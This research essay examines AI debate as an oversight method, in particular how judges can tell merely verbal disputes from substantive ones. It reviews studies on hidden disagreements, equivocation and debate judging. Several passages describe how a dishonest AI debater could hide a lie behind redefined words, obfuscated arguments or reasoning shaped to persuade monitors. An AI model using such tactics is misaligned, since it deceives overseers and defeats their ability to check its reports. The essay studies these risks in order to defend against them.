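Half a win can also be too much. Fozzy and Guido's dispute about the world's population is verbal, but Fozzy's answer is correct. If a verdict of "verbal" gave each debater half a win, a dishonest debater could copy Guido's mistake on purpose. It could argue for a false answer, explain at the end that by "billion" it meant a million million, and get half a win instead of nothing. Bob could do the same by announcing that an agent "deceives" someone only when it is under oath. A draw is fair only if both senses are reasonable readings of the question, so the judge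 also has to know what the person who asked it meant.

### Mistakes and their costs

The rule can mistake a substantive dispute for a verbal one. If an agent had lied, the record would then describe the lie as a difference over vocabulary. The rule can also mistake a verbal dispute for a substantive one. If the agent hadn't lied, one debater would then win for using "deceive" in the judge's preferred sense, and training would reinforce that choice of word. A developer deciding whether to release the agent should probably worry more about the first mistake. It could treat a "verbal" verdict as a reason to read the facts that the debaters agreed on, and never as clearance for the agent. Prover-estimator debate is similarly cautious. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that it can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both.

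Vocabulary exhaustion makes it more likely, for some words, that a substantive dispute will be mistaken for a verbal one. If the judge bars "good", "right", "valuable" and "should", debaters who disagree about whether an agent gave good advice may have no other way to say so, and the rule would classify their dispute as verbal. Developers could exempt certain words, so that a failed search for other wording leads to no verdict, but debaters would then have a reason to phrase as much as possible in those words.

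It may be better to change the question. Chalmers suggests that philosophers ask what role they want something like belief or meaning to play, and what could play that role, instead of asking what it is. A developer who asks whether an agent deceived a user may really want to know whether to trust its next report. The developer could find out more directly by asking how often the agent reports tests that it hasn't run, which doesn't require defining "deceive". This approach is less helpful for "good", because it is hard to describe what we want good advice to do without using the concept again.

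Repeated elimination can also take many steps, because each new statement contains words that a debater could challenge. If every statement had five such words, checking all of them to a depth of three would take 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 challenges. A debate that followed only one path would need three challenges, but it would leave the other words unexamined.

Statements also tend to get longer as the judge bars more words, which gives a dishonest debater room for an obfuscated argument. In the lying agent case, Bob could replace "deceive" with a list of 30 conditions about what the agent represented, what it was trying to achieve and what the user already knew. He could then say that the debaters agree on all 30, so only the word is in dispute. Alice might be sure that the list misdescribes the agent somewhere but be unable to say where, like the debater who knows that a number has factors but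 can't find them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how developers might argue that a system trained with debate is safe. Its requirements include the absence of obfuscated arguments, a stability assumption and good human input.

A limit on sensitivity would give Alice some protection. If all 30 conditions have to be true, the sensitivity is 30, so a limit of 10 would rule out the list. But it would also rule out an honest definition with 30 parts. Alice can do without a definition of her own if she can find one sentence about what the agent represented when it wrote its report, and the judge can recognise that the sentence isn't just "deceive" in other words.

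## How well do language models notice that a word is being used in two senses?

The elimination rule works only if someone, perhaps a neutral model, notices that a word may be causing the dispute.

In the simplest version of this task, a model reads one sentence and picks the dictionary sense of a word in it, for example whether "bank" means a business or the side of a river. Meconi and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found, according to *Inspicio* (2026), that the best models, such as GPT-4o, came close to systems built for the task but did worse than expert human annotators. Models are still weak on rare senses, according to a 2026 overview by Navigli described in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026).

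Both senses of "go round" fit the sentence about the man and the squirrel, so choosing a dictionary sense would not settle the dispute. To notice that the speakers are using the phrase differently, a model has to work out what each of them means by it.

### Agreeing to refresh the graph

*Illusion of Alignment*, by Kaiming Liu, Fuwen Luo and colleagues, is about conversations that end in verbal agreement, where the participants appear to agree but mean different things. In one example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging it, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version of the software that a client still uses, but the engineer studies the modern version, PyTorch.

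Transcripts of real meetings aren't labeled with the speakers' hidden differences, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write invented dialogues. For each one, the model made up two colleagues with private aims and unstated assumptions, and gave them two to four differences, including at least one term they would use in different senses. It then wrote a conversation in which neither explained what they meant. The test set has 300 of these dialogues, from fields such as medicine, law and software engineering.

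In one dialogue, Nina, a product manager, and Leo, a data scientist, discuss a system that looks for insider trading. Analysts have complained that it sends them too many repetitive cases, so Nina and Leo agree to "refresh the graph" before the next round of reviews. Nina means running the existing program again on recent data with cleaner filters, while Leo means changing how the program builds the graph.

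The team compared two ways of finding such differences. In one, a model read the transcript and listed any hidden disagreements. In the other, the model wrote multiple-choice questions that Nina and Leo answered separately, and choosing different options revealed a difference.

There are good reasons for using questions. If Nina and Leo knew that they disagreed, they would probably have said so in the meeting, and if they don't know, asking them whether they disagree won't help. The transcript doesn't help much either, because it contains no objections or hesitation. Multiple-choice answers are also easy to compare, since we only need to check whether Nina and Leo chose the same letter.

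A model still has to decide which differences matter. In the tests on invented dialogues, Gemini 3 Flash played each participant with access to that person's private aims, assumptions and thoughts, but not the other's. GPT-5.4 then rejected questions if the answers differed only because of poor wording, if the participants had already discussed the point openly, or if an earlier question covered it.

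### What the scores mean

The team scored each model by *F1*, which combines two measures. *Precision* (*P*) is the share of a model's questions that reveal a planted difference. *Recall* (*R*) is the share of the planted differences that the questions reveal. F1 is

2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

A model the team had trained for the task wrote five questions for Nina and Leo's meeting. Four of them revealed the four planted differences, and the fifth asked about one of those differences again. Its precision was 0.8 and its recall was 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. F1 is low if either measure is low. A model that asked one perfect question about a meeting with ten differences would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, but an F1 of only 0.18.

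GPT-5.4 averaged an F1 of 32.2% when it listed disagreements directly and 49.5% when it wrote questions. All nine models scored higher when writing questions, by 13.5 percentage points on average, but none reached 50%.

GPT-5.4 scored zero on Nina and Leo's meeting, although it asked what they thought would change when they refreshed the graph. The possible answers were new data, new rules for building the graph, both, or neither. They each chose "both", so their answers didn't show the difference between them. Some of GPT-5.4's other questions revealed real differences that nobody had planted, but F1 doesn't count those.

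The same problem appeared when the team asked models to pick the four most ambiguous expressions in a dialogue and write a question about each. GPT-5.4's F1 fell to 9.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.9%. The two models picked expressions connected to planted differences about equally often, but GPT-5.4 tended to offer general senses of an expression as the options, and both participants' meanings often fell under the same one. A program that chose the phrases with the most dictionary senses scored only 2.2%. A debate judge who correctly suspects that "safe" is ambiguous might similarly fail to identify the two meanings the debaters are using.

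Models did much better when they could see what the participants hadn't said. GPT-5.4's score rose to 74.1% when it could read their unspoken thoughts, to 82.0% when it could read their private aims and assumptions instead, and to 84.4% when it could read all of these. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 28.0% to 76.4% with the same information. Liu and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack information about the participants, and that reasoning harder about the transcript would not make up for it. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because GPT-5.4 invented the assumptions and the planted differences together, so the assumptions may sometimes have almost revealed the answers.

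### Differences over words and other differences

Liu and colleagues sorted all but a few of the differences into six kinds. The table gives each kind's share of the differences in the test set and in a study of real meetings. The last two columns give recall on the test set for GPT-5.4 and for the model trained for the task.

| Kind | What the participants differ over | Share of test set | Share in real meetings | GPT-5.4 recall | Trained model recall |
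|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a term means | 24.2% | 18.1% | 61.5% | 49.1% |
| Referential | Which particular thing they are talking about | 15.8% | 2.6% | 35.8% | 37.4% |
| Criterial | What standard shows that a shared goal has been met | 23.3% | 31.9% | 67.1% | 65.4% |
| Scopal | What a task includes | 18.2% | 16.4% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Presuppositional | What everyone already knows or has decided | 4.8% | 7.8% | 51.7% | 56.9% |
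| Procedural | How to carry out an agreed plan | 13.3% | 20.7% | 58.8% | 58.1% |

GPT-5.4 found definitional differences more often than most other kinds, so they don't seem especially hard for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 41.2% of them and Qwen3-8B found 25.8%.

The definitional category is also narrower than Chalmers's idea of a disagreement about meaning. Suppose two colleagues agree that a report should be "finished" by Friday, but one expects a draft and the other a version that a lawyer has checked. This could count as a criterial difference, because they apply different standards, but it could also be about what "finished" means. The true share of differences that depend on meaning may therefore be well above 24.2%.

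Qwen3-8B was first trained on questions that GPT-5.4 had written about 300 training dialogues, and then with reinforcement learning on 1,200 dialogues, with F1 as the reward. Its score rose from 28.0% to 51.8%. This is not statistically different from GPT-5.4's 49.5%, but the trained model is far smaller.

The team also tested the method at 18 real working meetings with 43 participants. Three models wrote questions from each transcript, and the participants answered them without knowing which model had written them. Whenever their answers differed, the participants said whether the question had revealed a real disagreement that the meeting had left hidden. The trained model's questions revealed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that at least one participant confirmed, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for the original Qwen3-8B.

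If every participant had to confirm a disagreement, the trained model's figure fell to 1.22 hidden disagreements per meeting and GPT-5.4's to 0.61. Liu and colleagues prefer the looser standard because sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation can recognise a difference. But the stricter figure is a useful check, since one participant could mistake a badly worded question for a real disagreement.

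### Separate questions for two debaters

AI debate could use the same method if a neutral model wrote multiple-choice questions for saved copies of both debaters.

There is some evidence that the method works between AI systems. Liu and colleagues had two copies of Qwen3-8B discuss programming tasks before one of them wrote the code. The pair solved 21.6% of the tasks this way, 21.0% when asked to check for hidden disagreements themselves, and 25.0% when the trained model questioned them separately and they discussed any differences in their answers.

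The gain was larger in a test where each member of a group had information that the others lacked. Separate questions raised the share of correct answers from 24.6% to 35.4%. Self-checking raised it to only 26.2%, even though it added more than four times as much discussion. The trained model's questions also raised the score of teams of GPT-5.4 agents on this test from 66.2% to 73.8%. Many of the differences in these experiments were probably about information or plans rather than words.

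But all these participants were trying to co-operate. Nina had nothing to gain by misreporting what she meant by "refresh the graph", while a debater has a reason to choose whichever meaning supports its side. This is true even of a copy saved before the debate began, because it would already have an assigned answer to defend.

A debate judge's task is also different, because the debaters already disagree openly. If Alice and Bob answer one more question differently, the judge learns little about whether their dispute is verbal. The judge needs to know whether they would agree on every relevant question that avoids the disputed word.

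Matching answers are hard to interpret because a poor question can also produce them, as GPT-5.4's question to Nina and Leo did. GPT-5.4 missed about 42% of the planted differences. If a questioner missed real disagreements between debaters as often, and 100 out of 1,000 disputes were verbal as in the earlier example, only about a fifth of its "verbal" verdicts would be right. The true share should be higher, because debaters have a reason to point out their disagreements, whereas Nina and Leo didn't know about theirs.

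Developers may also be able to read the reasoning a debater writes before speaking. This reasoning resembles the unspoken thoughts that helped GPT-5.4 so much in the invented dialogues, but the speakers in those dialogues didn't write their thoughts for an audience. If debaters learn that the judge reads their reasoning, training could teach them to make it support their case.

### Is chocolate made from sugar?

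In *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, Allen and Groth (2025) studied open disagreements, which are closer to what a debate judge sees. Researchers often test language models against a database of facts and treat every mismatch as a factual error, but a model might reject a statement because it uses one of the words in a different sense.

Allen and Groth took 250 statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and paired each with a summary of a relevant Wikipedia article. They had nine models from 2023 and 2024 read each summary, judge whether the statement was true, and explain why. They then used GPT-4o to check the explanations for disagreements about meaning.

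The models rejected between 10.4% and 50.4% of the statements. GPT-4o attributed 219 of the 554 rejections (about 40%) to a disagreement about meaning. Those 219 rejections were 9.7% of all the statements the models checked. The share ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o itself to 26.4% for the small model Mistral 7B.

In one case, Wikidata listed sugar as a material that chocolate is made from. Claude 3 Haiku rejected this, explaining that chocolate is made from cacao seeds and that sugar is added to make sweet chocolate but isn't a primary ingredient. If we bar the phrase "made from", nothing seems left to dispute, since the database and the model both allow that chocolate can contain sugar. The method of elimination would therefore classify the disagreement as verbal.

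Another statement gave Mary II as the monarch who followed James II of England. Claude 3 Haiku answered that she "did not immediately follow James II, but rather replaced him". Allen and Groth treat this as a disagreement about "followed by", which is plausible because the answer still has Mary taking over from James. But "immediately" could also imply a gap between their reigns, which would make this a disagreement about history. A debate judge could find out by asking whether anyone else reigned between them, whereas GPT-4o had to decide from the explanation alone.

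The most serious limitation is that no human experts checked GPT-4o's judgments. Allen and Groth acknowledge that some of the apparent disagreements about meaning might be artefacts of how models process and produce language, or other errors such as invented facts or a misread summary. They also call their sample small. The results for Mistral 7B add to these doubts. The model rejected half of the statements, and GPT-4o attributed 52% of those rejections to disagreement about meaning. But a weak model that wrongly rejects a statement still has to give a reason, and it may object to a word because that is easy.

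Allen and Groth therefore propose a larger test with human-labelled answers. It would include words whose standards vary, such as "tall" and "fast", and clear cases with no difference in meaning, to measure false alarms. Such a test would also be useful for debate judges. The original experiment could only find differences that led a model to reject a statement. If a model took "Chocolate is made from sugar" to mean that sugar is the main ingredient, and accepted it, the experiment would have counted the answer as correct because it agreed with Wikidata.

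The distinction also affects how a developer should fix a mismatch. A model that is wrong about a fact needs the correct fact. For a model that understands "made from" differently, Allen and Groth suggest defining the term in the prompt or improving how the database represents the relation.

### Knowing how to ride a bike in English and Japanese

Two copies of the same model may also use a phrase differently if they are working in different languages. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with the phrase "know how" in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025). They started from an earlier survey about a person who has never skied but has learned about it from textbooks and videos. In that survey, 68% of Japanese speakers asked in Japanese said this person knows how to ski, compared with only 19% of English speakers asked in English.

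The pattern reversed for a person who gains the ability to sing well artificially, without training. 79% of English speakers and 17% of Japanese speakers said that the person knows how to sing well. Mizumoto and colleagues think the English and Japanese phrases express different concepts, even though each is the correct translation of the other. They checked the translations by having DeepL and ChatGPT translate such sentences back and forth.

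They then directly asked chatbots from 2024 and GPT-4o similar questions. One was about a person who becomes able to ride a bike in the same artificial way. GPT-4o said in all 20 English trials that this person knows how to ride a bike, but in none of the 20 Japanese trials. When the researchers increased the randomness of its answers, it still said yes every time in English, and it said yes in 12 out of 100 trials in Japanese.

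If two copies of GPT-4o debated this question through a translator, one in English and one in Japanese, they could agree about everything that happened to the cyclist and still give opposite answers. Cross-examination would not reveal the problem, because each copy would answer consistently in its own language.

The researchers also told the chatbots that their answers differed between the two languages and asked them to think again. The chatbots usually treated the difference as a mistake. Only Gemini sometimes defended both answers, and its reasons were confused. This was partly because the researchers asked for the chatbot's "real answer", which suggests that only one answer can be right. Debate judges receive a similar suggestion when their instructions say that exactly one debater is honest.

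A difference between a model's answers in two languages may not reflect a difference in meaning. GPT-4o answered in both languages that the person who had only studied skiing did not know how to ski, although most Japanese speakers said the opposite. Microsoft's Copilot, which uses GPT-4o, matched the majority of speakers in both languages on the skiing and singing cases, but the researchers asked it each question only five times. Copilot also gave different answers in the two languages to a simple question about whether someone knew how to solve a puzzle, and its explanation showed that it had misunderstood the question in Japanese. A judge who saw only the answers could not tell this mistake from a difference in meaning.

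### When someone is trying to mislead the model

No published test appears to measure whether a judge can recognise a verbal dispute during an adversarial debate. The closest evidence comes from *Truth or Sophistry?*, in which Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether misleading arguments could persuade models to abandon correct answers. Equivocation was one of the ten fallacies they used.

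Earlier researchers had also tried to persuade models with fallacies, on topics such as whether the school day should be longer. Shen and colleagues object that a model that changes its mind about such a topic hasn't necessarily made a mistake. They used questions with a known answer and tested each model in three steps:

1. The model answers the question. The test continues only if the answer is correct.
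2. The model sees the false answer stated without an argument. The test stops if the model accepts it.
3. The model reads up to three arguments for the false answer, all based on the same fallacy, and answers the question again after each one.

In one example, the question is which element is most abundant in the earth's crust, and the correct answer is oxygen. One argument for silicon is that an element is truly "abundant" only if it stands alone, "like gold in a vault", whereas oxygen is bound up in rocks and water. The next is that abundance should be measured by usefulness, and that silicon is useful because it gives the crust its structure.

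After three arguments based on equivocation, DeepSeek-V3 had avoided the false answer in 86.8% of cases, GPT-4 in 79.5% and Llama 3.1 405B in only 29.4%. Larger Llama models were more resistant to fallacies in general, with average scores of 59.8%, 70.4% and 77.2% from the smallest of the three sizes to the largest. But their scores for equivocation were 26.4%, 20.3% and 29.4%, so the largest model did hardly better than the smallest. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. In a separate test, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 percentage points.

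A model can also resist an argument without recognising what is wrong with it. If it knows the crust is mostly oxygen, it can keep its answer without noticing that "abundant" has changed its meaning. A debate judge often can't do this because it doesn't know the answer. But a judge would hear from an honest debater who could point out the change, and the models in this experiment had no such help.

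Some of the arguments state the change openly, such as the one about usefulness, which includes an instruction to redefine "abundance". A model that switched to silicon might have understood and accepted the new definition. It would then still agree with the researchers about how much oxygen the crust contains, and disagree only about the word, but the experiment would count its switch as a failure of reasoning.

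A judge can also be too suspicious. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) tested whether models could tell fallacious sentences, including equivocations, from sound ones. DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, which answer without a long reasoning stage, did better overall than Claude 3.7 with extended thinking and o3-mini. The reasoning models were more likely to call a sound sentence fallacious. A debate judge with this tendency could penalise an honest debater for an ambiguity that didn't affect the argument.

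A direct test could use pairs of debates like the two versions of the "deceive" case. Researchers would set up the debaters' positions, so they would know which dispute was verbal and could measure how often a judge identified it correctly. They could then repeat the test with a debater rewarded for making the judge choose wrongly.

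## What do debate experiments show about judges and unclear questions?

Most debate experiments can't show whether judges notice verbal disputes, because researchers remove unclear questions before the debates begin. They choose questions with one right answer and count how often the judge finds it.

### Questions with one right answer

Barnes and colleagues looked for physics questions with six properties. Two of these were that attentive judges should often get the answer wrong while debaters reliably get it right, and that anyone who understands the problem can see it clearly has one right answer. Several promising questions failed the one-right-answer requirement. The team noticed only when they tried to write dishonest arguments and found that the questions were underspecified, leaving a reasonable case for a different answer. They hoped that changing the set-up would often fix this.

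It made sense to leave these questions out, because the team wanted to know whether honest debaters could reliably win, and a question with two defensible answers has no clearly dishonest side. Their experience also suggests a way to find unclear questions in advance. Someone could write the strongest case for the supposedly wrong answer, then check whether it depends on reading a word differently.

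The experiments of 2022 to 2024 also relied mostly on answer keys, often for reading-comprehension questions. According to the history in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, short debates did not help judges at first. Later debates helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but the results were less consistent without that advantage. Researchers keep choosing questions with known answers because, according to the same paper, a debate about a question with no right answer may change a judge's mind without improving the judgment.

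High accuracy on such questions is weak evidence that a judge can recognize verbal disputes. Suppose five questions out of 100 are ambiguous, although the answer key gives one answer to each. A judge who gets the other 95 right and guesses between two answers on these five will score 97.5% on average without noticing any ambiguity. That is well above the OpenAI team's 90% target.

The team's advice to judges also depends on clear questions. Judges could treat a claim as true if both debaters accepted it, since at least one debater was supposed to be honest. This saves a lot of work but is unsafe when the debaters understand the claim differently. If Alice and Bob accept "The displacement increases" in different senses, the judge may take it in a third sense in which it is false.

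### Debates about science and technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, reports five experiments with a total of 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

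In the main human experiment, 92 people each judged one debate alone. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, because 19 people switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. Another 80 people questioned a single model that argued for one answer, an arrangement called *consultancy*. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Combining the votes of three people, with more weight given to confident ones, produced the highest accuracy, 65.3% after the debate compared with 45.8% before it.

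AI judges benefited less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Many of their human judges lacked facts, such as whether anyone had ever built a supersonic airliner. A judge in the squirrel debate may know all the facts except that Alice and Bob mean different things. These results don't show whether the judge would learn that from a debate.

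To stop debaters from converging on the same view, the instructions in this experiment required each one to keep to a broader position on the topic. For example, the debater with the false statement about American aviation policy had to argue as though nobody had developed reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers explain that the models' training encourages them to be truthful, so they might otherwise exploit ambiguous language and end up saying the same thing in different words. The researchers therefore expected that giving two copies of a model opposite sides could produce a merely verbal dispute, but we can't tell from their precaution how often this would have happened.

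On one interpretation, some of the wording still left room for verbal disputes, although the researchers treat one statement in every pair as true. In the debate on aviation policy, the true statement was that a US ban on supersonic passenger flights had constrained "the existing market". The debater defending it dated the ban to 1973 and Concorde's first commercial service to 1976. On those dates, whether there was an existing market depends on whether a market can exist before anyone sells a ticket. The opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." By saying "functionally", that debater could admit that Concorde flew and still deny that supersonic aircraft existed.

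The broader positions had a similar problem. One said that people have developed aircraft that can travel at or above the speed of sound, and the other said that none can do so *reliably*. Both could be true if "reliably" sets a high enough standard. In another debate, one side held that scientists have captured images of a black hole, and the other that a direct image is impossible because no light can escape. Someone who knows that the famous picture shows glowing gas around a dark centre could accept both. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. Some judges whose answers were marked wrong may therefore have known the facts but read a word differently.

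### Claims that a judge can check

Coding problems leave less room for ambiguity, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a critic decided whether to agree with it, so neither had to defend an assigned side. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

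The team compared debate with consultancy for five combinations of models, using an average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised this average by 14 to 16 percentage points for three combinations, though one of them gained only 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no clear difference for the other two. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions because the critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail.

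Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them as testimony. In the two combinations without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling solutions apart, and judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. The researchers caution that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and that the result may not extend to work that a program can't verify.

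A judge who checked every observation in the squirrel debate would find them all true. When all the evidence on both sides is true but the conclusions still conflict, the judge has good reason to suspect that the dispute is about the meaning of a word. A judge who only summarises what each side said would miss this sign.

In the experiment, later rounds of argument also made no measurable difference to the judge. One good criticism is often enough if it includes an input that breaks a program. But it may not be enough in a verbal dispute, because Alice's and Bob's opening statements don't show that each would accept the other's observations. A judge usually learns that from their replies.

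### Moral questions

A few experiments have used questions without an answer key. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, began with 300 questions about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked four models for their views, reworded the questions and asked again. They discarded every question on which any model's view changed with the wording, which left 145.

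The filter was meant to keep questions on which the debaters had stable beliefs. But we'd also expect a model's view to change with the wording if a question contains an unclear word, so the filter probably removed some of the questions that matter most here. It may have removed others because a model was undecided.

The models then debated the remaining questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, which had to choose one of two positions. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they had earlier said they believed. But when the researchers described a judge who was likely to hold the opposite view, the models often chose to defend that view. A debater that adopts a judge's opinion to win might also adopt the judge's meaning of a word.

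In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge made 24 decisions on each question, with different debaters and orders of presentation. On average, 84.5% of the decisions on a question favoured the same position. Carro and colleagues think the judge's existing beliefs played a substantial role. A judge who always understood a word in the same sense would be equally consistent, so consistent decisions don't show that a dispute was about the facts.

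Clear writing isn't a reliable sign of sincerity either. The team had another model compare arguments for clarity, defined partly as unambiguous language. It usually rated the arguments that went against the debater's own beliefs as clearer.

Most of the example questions ask what someone should do. One asks whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Two debaters who disagree about this will probably still disagree whichever word they have to avoid, because one wants the scientist to stop and the other doesn't. It is less clear whether a disagreement over "Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) a threat to humanity?" would be substantive, because debaters could agree that the chance of disaster is 2% and still disagree about whether that makes AGI a "threat". The study did not test this distinction, which is an interpretation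 of the questions.

### Who is to blame for the Disneyland dispute?

Questions that ask for a label give debaters more opportunity to disagree about words. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) took 1,000 of the dilemmas on which commenters disagreed most from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated whether to blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, and could also answer that there was not enough information. No separate judge decided the outcome, and a debate ended when the models gave the same verdict or after four rounds.

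When two models answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas and failed to agree on 9% to 17%. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of dilemmas, while the other two models did so in 28% to 41%. But when Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 could read its answer, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round, compared with about 40% when the order was reversed.

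Telling Claude and GPT-4.1 to prioritize convincing their opponent also raised the share of debates without agreement from 9.4% to 18.4%. A judge should therefore be cautious about treating a long disagreement as a sign that the dispute is substantive, because the debaters may only be following instructions to keep arguing.

One published debate is about a man whose girlfriend wants them to visit Disneyland in Florida. She says it's a dealbreaker, and he would rather save for a house. Claude and GPT-4.1 blamed neither of them in all four rounds. Gemini gave three different verdicts:

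| Round | Whom Gemini blamed | What it wrote about the girlfriend | What it wrote about the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The girlfriend | It was unreasonable to make the trip a dealbreaker | He had no obligation to pay for it |
| 2 | The girlfriend | She was holding the relationship hostage | An offer to go eventually might change things |
| 3 | Both | She was somewhat unreasonable but could have her own priorities | He could have tried harder to compromise |
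| 4 | Neither | Her needs were for her to define | He was entitled to his own priorities |

The models' account of what the couple had done hardly changed. Much of their disagreement may have come from applying different standards of blame to the same behaviour, though this is an interpretation and not a finding of the study. Gemini first blamed the girlfriend for being unreasonable. GPT-4.1 replied that there was no cruelty, selfishness or neglect, but Gemini hadn't accused her of cruelty or neglect.

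Alternatively, Gemini may have changed its moral opinion. Asking all three models whether she should drop her demand would have helped distinguish these explanations. If they had agreed on this and on what the man should do, they would have had little left to dispute except the label. If Gemini had said she should drop it and Claude had said she needn't, their disagreement would have been substantive.

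Another dilemma comes from a 17-year-old whose father has discovered that he has an adult daughter and a granddaughter. The boy doesn't regard them as "actual family" because they didn't grow up with him. Claude replied that they are biologically related to him. Neither the boy nor Claude disputes the other's fact, so their disagreement about the word "family" looks verbal. But there is also a substantive disagreement about whether he should spend time with the visitors, which Claude addressed too.

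Claude and GPT-4.1 both blamed the boy in the first round, so they would have nothing left to debate. But models can agree on a verdict for different reasons. When two models agreed, their explanations shared only about three out of five values, such as personal autonomy or honest communication, according to a model that classified the values. Some of this difference is noise, because the classifier repeated only about four out of five values when it ran again.

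The definition of a label may also affect a model's verdict. Gemini blamed both sides in about 25% of the dilemmas when it judged alone, but in only 6% to 7% in the first round of debates with simultaneous answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen think the debate instructions caused the drop. But the prompt for judging alone also had a longer definition of the label, which added that both people "should be held responsible". The experiment can't separate the effect of this addition from the effects of the other changes.

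### Judges who lack the debaters' concepts

Judges know words like "family" and "to blame", but a judge may be unable to compare two debaters' meanings at all if the debaters rely on concepts the judge has never learned. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, and a user called bhauth disagreed about this in the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), a summary of the company's research.

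Shah doesn't expect the gap between debaters and judges to be so large that a judge couldn't understand the debaters' concepts even with unlimited time and explanation. Developers could keep the gap small by using each generation of aligned systems to help supervise the next. bhauth replied that such gaps are already a major problem in arguments between people, and estimated that a gap of roughly 35 IQ points is enough to cause it. Shah answered that people have far less time in their arguments and usually aim for both sides to understand a whole position, which debate theory doesn't require.

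Part of this exchange may itself be verbal, though neither of them describes it that way. When Shah denies that a judge "can't understand" a concept, he means that the judge could understand it given unlimited explanation. bhauth's evidence is that people fail to understand each other in ordinary arguments. Both claims could be true. If we bar the phrase "can't understand", at least two real questions remain: whether enough explanation would eventually teach a judge any concept the debaters need, and whether a judge could learn it in the time a real debate allows.

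Existing experiments don't settle either question. Judges in the early OpenAI debates made mistakes partly because the debaters were evasive. People in the 2026 experiments learned from debates with a much more knowledgeable model, but one sentence was often enough to explain terms such as "exascale computing".

A better experiment would teach judges an unfamiliar concept, with explanations ranging from a paragraph to several hours, and then have them apply it to new cases. Researchers could compare the judges' answers with the debaters' and repeat the test with judges of different abilities. If longer explanations kept bringing the answers closer together, that would support Shah. If the improvement stopped early, and earlier for weaker judges, that would support bhauth. Even a result in Shah's favour might be of limited use if a judge needed a week to learn a concept and had ten minutes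 to decide.

Another commenter suggested narrowing the gaps by adding controlled noise to a strong model's internal activity to produce a series of slightly weaker versions. bhauth doubted this would help, because small changes to a model can cause sudden jumps in how parts of it work. Running the same experiment on such a series would show whether the ability to apply a concept improves gradually or in jumps.

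Shah also argued that penalising debaters who contradict themselves under cross-examination gives honest debaters an advantage, so training should encourage honesty. bhauth objected that a debater would then have to both persuade the judge and keep its position on every sub-argument, and that the second goal is poorly defined. For example, if several sub-arguments depend on the same point, it is unclear how much weight each should have.

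Checking for consistency can help a judge who knows little, because noticing that two answers conflict can be easier than telling which is right. But the judge must still know whether the two answers are about the same thing. If a debater says that an iceberg's displacement increases and later says that it doesn't, a judge who has never learned what displacement is can't tell whether the debater changed its claim or understood the second question differently.

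### What a judge can do

A judge who suspects a dispute is about words can ask both debaters, separately, the same question about a particular case. In the debate about supersonic flight, the judge could ask when a paying passenger first flew faster than sound. If both answered 1976, they would agree about the event, and the judge could ask why one of them thought a market existed in 1973. If one answered "never", their dispute would be factual, and the judge could check it.

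Having both debaters classify the same set of cases can help even a judge who doesn't understand the term they are using, because the judge can still see where their answers differ. The judge could then ask about the facts of those cases.

The judge can also ask each debater to restate its claim without the key term. Choosing which term to bar is often the hard part. Qualifiers are good ones to try first, especially if only one side uses them, as with "reliably" and "functionally" in the supersonic debate. Without those words, the second debater would have to say what Concorde failed to do, such as carry passengers or fly on schedule. For labels such as "to blame", the judge can ask what each person should do next.

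If neither step helps, the judge can decline to decide and record the readings that remain. Developers could then leave the case out of training. Offering this option isn't enough. In the moral dilemmas, the models chose "not enough information" for at most 1.6% of cases in the first round of simultaneous debates, although that label was meant for missing facts rather than unclear words. Judges would probably need an explicit instruction, such as to decline when both sides' evidence is true and the answer depends on how they read a word.

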